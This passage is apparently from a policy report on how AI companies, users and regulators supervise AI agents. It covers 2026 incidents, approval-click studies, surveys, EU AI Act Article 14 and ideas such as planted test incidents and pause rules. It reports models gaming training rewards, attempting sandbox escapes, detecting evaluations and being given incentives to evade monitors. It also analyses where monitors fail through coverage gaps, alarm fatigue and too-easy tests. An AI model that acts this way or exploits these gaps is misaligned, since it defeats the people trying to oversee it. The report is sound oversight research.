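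Confidence and deadlines could also have acted together, since a manager in a hurry has a reason to accept the first reassuring test of a sandbox and not run another. Anthropic's incidents suggest that confidence can do harm even when there is less pressure, because the company's false belief about the internet connection is documented and a simple check would have corrected it. The evidence that OpenAI communicated poorly and misjudged which risks mattered most is stronger than the evidence that it generally believed its oversight was adequate.

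### Supervision before and after the incidents

Both companies put much more effort into supervision in 2026, but Anthropic started before it knew of any of these incidents. In April its security team began a company-wide push because its new Mythos models had become an attractive target for attackers and its staff were using far more autonomous agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

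Anthropic was also repairing its training at the time. Supervision had worked quickly in February, when the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards and discarded three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The reviewers may have been complacent, but people who see many false alarms will sometimes dismiss a real one even when they are trying hard.

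In April, Anthropic was worried enough to reorganise much of the company, but it still monitored cybersecurity evaluations only lightly. It later said that work had missed these evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". A company can have little confidence in its oversight as a whole and still trust it too much in one area. Anthropic's July report offers a possible explanation, which is that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk because nothing in it is real.

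After the July disclosures, Anthropic briefly paused its internal cybersecurity tests and kept some riskier training on hold for several weeks. It added a monitor that can block an attempted escape as it happens, and began checking most other internal use of its agents after the fact. After the incidents it disclosed in October, including the false police tip, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

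OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its next models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in training or evaluations. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Anthropic, by contrast, said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

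These changes fit link (b) in reverse, since supervision rose after confidence fell. But OpenAI gives another reason, early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. A company that expects a more dangerous model should spend more on supervision even if its opinion of its oversight hasn't changed. Both companies had also embarrassed themselves in public, so Redwood Research's argument about measures adopted to satisfy outsiders applies too.

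One change, however, may weaken supervision. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. People assessing a model could find it harder to object when they work beside those who need to ship it. The article also gives an argument for the move, that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. That argument deserves some weight, because little of what staff saw in May and June reached the leaders who restarted the tests.

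OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model as opposed to training it. The estimate is useful because companies seldom publish such figures. The percentage is relative to monitored inference, which is only part of the company's computing. If monitored inference made up a third of the total, for example, monitoring would add less than 7 per cent to the company's overall computing.

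The figure also changes one prediction of the bank model, that a growing AI business could keep paying for monitoring software because its cost barely depends on volume. OpenAI's monitors first check every token (a small piece of text) that an AI model produces, then send suspicious cases to more expensive investigators. Their cost therefore rises with the amount of work, much as it does for human reviewers paid by the task. In the bank model, that kind of spending is the easiest to lose as confidence returns.

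## How users and companies supervise AI agents

Most people who supervise AI agents work outside the companies that build them. They are programmers who let an agent edit their code, or managers who decide which of an agent's actions need human approval. Researchers can count some of what these supervisors do, such as how often they turn off an agent's requests for approval, but the counts don't record what the supervisors believed.

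### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised it in late 2025 and early 2026, when its default setting required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, stopping it partway through about 9 per cent of its turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of work), compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

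Users who give an agent full automatic approval differ in how much they supervise it. A programmer who turns off approval requests may still read every changed line before using the code. This moves supervision to a better time, since a finished change is often easier to judge than a single command. A programmer who uses the code without checking it has stopped supervising, which is complacent unless mistakes would be rare or harmless.

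Anthropic favours the first explanation for its experienced users, because people who had stopped watching would not interrupt more. But turning off the requests could cause some of the increase. Users who turn them off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request and have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions could rise even if people stopped the agent no more often overall. The most common reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. In 32 per cent of cases the user wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as slight.

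The most experienced users were also unusually active. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence of justified reliance. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less is a sensible response to a better tool, but a rising success rate doesn't show that staff would notice a rare harmful action.

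Anthropic also had Claude classify about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or hunting for unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so supervision may be thinnest on the tasks with the most to check. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000.

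### How much an approval request catches

Turning off approval requests does less damage if users were not reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action. Careful users could also have a high approval rate, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 per cent. But an experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests that many people approve requests without checking them. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

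Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Readers can use the published totals to calculate how often each caught what the other missed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

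Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the commands and allowed the other 116. The testers caught 6 of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Using both checks would therefore have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, much as in the earlier example of two checkers who miss the same events.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The drop could reflect complacency growing with each harmless request, or it could reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command and those who reached 50 requests may have been the people who clicked through fastest. Growing complacency also can't explain most of the failures, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

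The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk. Real users might take more care, but they also see far fewer dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

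If the experiment is even roughly right, replacing human approvals with auto mode makes each action safer. It also encourages people to leave the agent running for hours, which is link (c). The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116, so a user who switched could run the agent almost eight times as much without increasing the number of dangerous commands that got through. If real users caught half of such commands, they could still run it more than four times as much. Business customers who adopted auto mode produced only about 25 per cent more proposed code changes, well within either limit unless they also gave the agent riskier work.

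Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the agent and wants people to use it for longer tasks. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Any later fall in approvals will be hard to interpret, because many users will have just kept the default.

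### What companies report

JumpCloud, which sells software for managing staff accounts and devices, reports in its *New Study* (2026) that the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40 to 25 per cent in six months. The share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11 to 26 per cent. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), published on JumpCloud's website, reports that automated review after the action is now the most common arrangement, at 44 per cent.

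The earlier figures probably come from JumpCloud's *Q1 2026 IT Trends* (2026), for which a polling firm surveyed 825 IT leaders at US and UK organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees in September 2025. If the second sample was about as large, chance could explain a difference of four or five points but not fifteen. A difference in who answered the two surveys is harder to rule out. Some companies may also have described their plans in the first survey and, after starting to use agents, their practices in the second.

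Krishna blames complacency, but she also observes that manual approvals come to feel like a bottleneck when agents work at machine speed. A manager who still doubts the agents might drop approvals for that reason, so the figures support link (b) only if other evidence shows that confidence had risen.

Surveys by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, provide a partial check. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* found that 20 per cent of respondents did not know how people oversaw AI decisions at their organisation.

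| Survey | Human approval or review | Least human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| JumpCloud | 25% require it before high-risk actions | 26% allow full autonomy |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 53% have it for higher-risk actions | 13% are fully autonomous |
| ISACA | 36% approve most actions beforehand | 11% step in only when alerted |

The surveys asked questions that differ too much to tell which survey is right. The other figures can't confirm the fall JumpCloud reported, because each covers a single point in time. The consultancy KPMG reported the opposite trend in early 2026, a sharp increase in requirements for people to validate what agents produce. Both trends could be real if companies stopped approving each action and started checking the finished work, as some users of Claude Code seem to have done.

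Direct evidence on confidence is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which 43 per cent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, so leaders were not generally overconfident then. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68 per cent of organisations were highly confident that they could see which agents were running, yet 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half of the organisations must have been highly confident and also have discovered unknown agents. Some of these may have been confident because they had just found the agents, but others were probably overestimating what they could see.

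Figures on spending are less useful because they seldom separate supervision from the rest of an AI budget. State of AI summarises a poll by the accountancy firm EY of 500 leaders at large American technology companies in early 2026. Ninety-five per cent planned to raise spending on AI, and 85 per cent put speed to market ahead of exhaustive checks before launch. They also reported that 52 per cent of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. Companies with many such projects may never have had much supervision to cut. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* describes a larger survey of 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, in which only 21 per cent said they had a mature system for governing agents.

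Approving more of an agent's actions doesn't necessarily improve its work. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed 518 people in July 2026 and found that those who approved every action they could got no better output than those who stepped in only when the stakes were high. But output quality is a poor measure of safety, since a check that prevents one disaster a year would barely affect it.

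### What scientists could check

A company can require human review without knowing whether its reviewers would find problems. Passi and Singh (2026) studied this problem in *The Oversight Fallacy* for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents, including Claude Code, could do ordinary research tasks by acceptable methods.

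In one task, the agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Its answer was within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they traced its steps, they found that it had used only one fly, which happened to be close to the average. Someone who checked only the answer would have accepted it, and might later have trusted the same shortcut with a less typical fly.

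The scientists found the error because they had records of the agent's work and time to read them. Other users may not have the records or the time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The record was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

Watching the right signal can be quicker. For a task about leg movements, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so a mistake would have been obvious if the two lines had risen and fallen together. An indexing error could easily go unnoticed in the same plot. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs and the graph looks plausible. Passi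 and Singh present this as real-time monitoring, but the team did not watch agents continuously, so the study is stronger evidence about checking afterwards.

The scientists could also steer an agent by putting more of the method into its instructions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and cost more to run with detailed ones. The scientists also worried that by writing detailed instructions they might do the difficult thinking for the agent, in which case its success would reveal little about how it would handle a vaguer request from a colleague.

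The fieldwork covered one laboratory, whose scientists were looking for failures. Most users have other work to finish and would probably find fewer. The cases are therefore useful evidence that a capable reviewer can miss errors, but they don't show that confidence made anyone check less. Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. They warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

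### Green's case against relying on a human reviewer

Ben Green made a similar argument about governments in 2022. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

He argues that reviewers miss errors and that an agency can weaken objections to a doubtful algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. If that person can't reliably correct the algorithm, the agency is using a system it might otherwise have had to improve or abandon, and it can blame the person when the system fails.

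In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in such programs, but it let judges consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green points out that judges often use this discretion in harsh and racially biased ways. He argues that if the court would not have accepted COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for accepting it with oversight.

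Blame can shift from a system to the people who use it. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators were at fault, but they had not chosen the system.

Green has plenty of evidence that reviewers struggle. In London, for example, police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. He also mentions an exception, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He has less evidence that the promise of review causes agencies to adopt bad systems. The Wisconsin ruling is the closest he has, because the court made human discretion a condition of use. But an agency under pressure to cut costs might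 adopt an algorithm whatever it believed about its reviewers. An imperfect algorithm can also be worth using if officials make more mistakes without it, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses part of Green's criticism by specifying what overseers must be able to do. The rules cover high-risk systems, which include those for certain uses in employment, education and policing. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training,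 authority and support.

Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before a deployer acts on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Separate checks matter because a second officer who has heard the first one's opinion may repeat the mistake. But the requirement need not apply to police if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it might not prevent a case like the one in Detroit.

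None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and delayed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, nobody can measure how well the rules work in practice.

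Under the same amendments, companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and need only take measures to support it. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones, as a reason, so the change is not an example of confidence leading to less training. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

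Awareness and training may not be enough. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. They also think a duty to make people aware of the bias would be hard to enforce. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still have too little time. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green mentions overseers with many cases to review on a tight schedule. Regulators could address that problem by interpreting Article 26's requirement for "necessary support" to include time.

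Recent experiments test only parts of what the Act requires. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse every dangerous command, but most did not use it. Nobody had warned them about automation bias. In the Pakistan trial, planted errors misled doctors despite their AI training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. A regulator might cite that word when asking a company what share of deliberately planted errors its reviewers catch, but the article doesn't set a minimum share.

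## Ways to keep confidence in line with performance

A company can learn what share of dangerous events its oversight catches by staging some of them. Airports have done this for more than two decades with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A message then shows the screener whether they caught or missed the fake threat. Managers get a detection rate for each screener, measured during ordinary work.

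The fake threats may also help screeners stay alert. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Test images make threats less rare for screeners, most of whom will never see a real bomb.

A company could test its supervision of AI agents in a similar way. It could insert an invented record of an agent stealing a password among the real ones and see whether the monitor flags it and whether the person who gets the alert acts on it. After its July incident, OpenAI began adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly test its controls. A tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it is suspicious. Anthropic now asks outside firms that run its cybersecurity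 tests to check the sandbox first by having the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.

### What a test is worth

The bank model can put a value on testing a monitor. Suppose the bank thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous events and a 20 per cent chance that it catches only half. The average detection rate is 82 per cent. As before, activity x earns 0.2√x and the chance of an accident costing 1 unit is x(1 − q).

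| What the bank does | Activity x | Chance of an accident | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the rate is 90% | 1 | 18% | 0.02 |
| Acts on the average rate, 82% | 0.31 | 5.6% | 0.056 |
| Learns the true rate first | 1 if it is 90%, 0.04 if it is 50% | 8.4% | 0.084 |

Each year, a perfect test is worth 0.064 of the cost of an accident to a bank that would otherwise have assumed 90 per cent, and 0.028 to a bank that would have acted on the average. If an accident costs $100 million, those figures are $6.4 million and $2.8 million a year. The first bank would gain more from the test but is less likely to pay for it, because it thinks it already knows the answer.

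For the more cautious bank, testing raises the chance of an accident from 5.6 to 8.4 per cent, because good results usually lead it to expand. Testing corrects mistaken confidence but does not address moral hazard, so the bank gains while other people may lose. If each accident also caused other people a loss of 9 units, the extra accidents would increase their average loss by about 0.26 units, nine times the bank's gain.

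A real test can only estimate the detection rate, but even a small one is useful. If the bank planted ten incidents and treated eight or more catches as a pass, it would earn 0.077 on average, about three-quarters of the cautious bank's gain from a perfect test.

### When passing a test misleads

These values depend on the monitor catching planted incidents as often as real ones. If the planted incidents are so easy that the monitor always passes, and the cautious bank takes this as proof of a 90 per cent detection rate, the bank expands to x = 1. Its average payoff then falls from 0.056 to 0.02, a larger loss than the gain from a perfect test.

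People can plant only the kinds of test incident they have thought of. American airports were already using test images when ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester had a fake bomb taped to his back, and staff missed it when they patted him down. Screeners' scores on images of bags did not measure how well they searched people.

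Developers may also adjust a monitor until it catches the known tests without getting better at catching anything else. Tests are less reliable, too, if the system being tested can tell them from real work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons not to rely on tests of a finished model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, also argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Training can worsen the problem by rewarding a model for avoiding detection. When Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

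A company can reduce these problems by keeping some tests secret from the monitor's developers, replacing them often, and asking people outside the team to write new ones. It can also check whether the monitor would have caught incidents discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of planted incidents but only half of the incidents discovered in other ways, the planted ones are probably too easy to catch.

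### Coverage and response time

A detection rate applies only to the activity the monitor covers. The share of runs covered is a useful first measure, but it can mislead if the danger is concentrated in the unmonitored runs. If a company monitors 95 per cent of runs and the other 5 per cent contain half of the dangerous events, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous events in the runs it covers will catch only 45 per cent of the total.

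Companies also need to measure how long it takes to stop a dangerous activity. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to investigate a serious alert before they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, agents could keep working for an hour, long enough for 1,200 agents taking one action a minute to take 72,000 actions.

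Anthropic's new monitor for cybersecurity tests avoids this delay by blocking a suspected escape before the action runs, but every false alarm then interrupts legitimate work. A monitor that only alerts people can be more sensitive.

### Rules fixed in advance

Measurements help only if someone acts on them, and a manager with a deadline may find reasons not to. A rule set in advance can make the safer action the default. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who let the June run continue would have had to justify continuing it.

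Pausing by default makes sense when a pause costs much less than an incident. For example, if a pause costs $50,000 and a breach costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5 per cent. OpenAI has little evidence yet of how well its rule works in practice. It is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert, for instance because the people on call are asleep or busy.

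The main risk is alarm fatigue. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of them but also flags one harmless action in a thousand. Staff then get about 1,009 alerts a day, and someone who dismissed them all without looking would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A second monitor that removed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real ones would leave about 18 alerts a day, eight of them real, but the share of dangerous actions detected would fall from 90 to 81 per cent.

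A time limit could also encourage staff to dismiss an alert as false just before they would have to pause. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings about training environments after reviewers wrongly dismissed some. A company could have someone else recheck a sample of dismissed alerts to measure how often staff make this mistake.

Another kind of rule ties the supervision budget to the amount of activity. Without one, the share of activity that is supervised can shrink even if nobody cuts the budget. If a team reads half of an agent's runs and the number of runs doubles every three months, after a year the same team reads about 3 per cent. Similarly, by the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them.

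Keeping supervision at a fixed share of activity may not be enough to hold the chance of an accident steady. If activity doubles, a company has to halve the share of dangerous events it misses. If that takes twice as much checking per action, the supervision budget has to quadruple. The budget may have to grow further for more capable models, because they can do more damage and may be better at hiding it. But a budget rule controls only spending. A company could meet the target by buying monitors that catch very little, so Redwood Research's argument about satisfying outsiders cheaply applies here too.

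A third option is to allow expansion only after oversight has met a measured standard. During its April freeze, Anthropic required staff to recertify every repaired training environment before using it again. For a monitor, the standard might be 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 90 per cent of planted incidents. It could meet this by catching all of 29 planted incidents, or at least 96 of 100.

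Good monitors can fail under such a rule. A monitor with a true detection rate of 95 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 incidents in a row, and a 44 per cent chance of catching 96 or more out of 100. A company whose monitor fails will be tempted to repeat the test until it passes, which makes the result less reliable. Longer tests reduce both problems but cost more.

Rules like these can also slow safety research. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, although those tests help developers learn how dangerous a model is. If a company pauses testing but releases the model on schedule, the pause could increase risk. That is a good reason to delay the release too and to repair the test environment quickly. Anthropic has since resumed the outside tests under stricter conditions, such as requiring testers to confirm that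 each task can be solved.

### Outside assessors

A company's staff may be reluctant to report weak oversight, and outsiders may know too little to detect it. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let independent assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with six people from METR. They have company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them.

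METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those cuts are justified.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside its models. The terms are clearest for the other two, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce. Each describes what it will examine, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

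| Assessor and company | Length | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No end date announced | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request cuts of confidential information |
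| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | The same, and no results about internal-only models |

The last restriction matters because an internal-only research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because the committee receives the full version.

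Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. These disclosures help readers judge how much confidence a favourable report deserves.

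The new terms are still an improvement on those of June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. But they fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

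Access to employees and messages would be particularly useful for studying belief. It might show, for example, why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue.

The best evidence that outside assessment can help comes from Anthropic, whose staff found a fourth break-in while gathering material for METR. This shows that preparing for an assessor can uncover problems before the assessor examines anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce's six-week assessment is short by that standard, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up in early 2027.

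Outside assessors can also create false confidence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have a government's legal powers. However, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their staff.

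In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Managers, investors or regulators who treat METR's involvement as proof of safety would be making the mistake described in link (a). The company's own reviewers might also check less carefully if they expect METR to catch what they miss.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A report might then state that a monitor caught 41 of 50 planted incidents in coding work, and that the assessors did not test it on training runs. Readers would be less likely to mistake this for a general endorsement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging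 Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Training, rotation and authority to stop work

People still have to respond to what tests and assessors find. In Bahner's experiments, exposure to failures helped people only with the kind they had seen, so companies should vary the failures they use in training. A reviewer who has practised only with missed alarms also needs to see false explanations, altered records and harmful actions that look routine.

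Rotating staff may help with both fatigue and habit. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing, about the time it took for complacency to appear in the 1993 flight simulation. A company could also move people between reviewing agents and other work every few months, so that newcomers question checks that others have stopped noticing. However, newcomers may not recognise subtle faults, so a team also needs experienced reviewers. The evidence for these longer rotations is weak, since it comes mainly from the aircraft-carrier research.

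Staff also need the authority to stop work without asking the manager whose deadline they would delay. OpenAI now lets the staff it alerts end an experiment, and it plans to specify who can approve a restart. Deciding to restart deserves as much care as deciding to stop, as OpenAI's quick restart in July showed.

Formal authority to stop work is of little use if employees expect to suffer for using it. An AI company could test whether its staff feel as free to stop work as sailors on an aircraft carrier do. It could plant an incident serious enough to justify stopping an expensive run, and see whether anyone stops the run.
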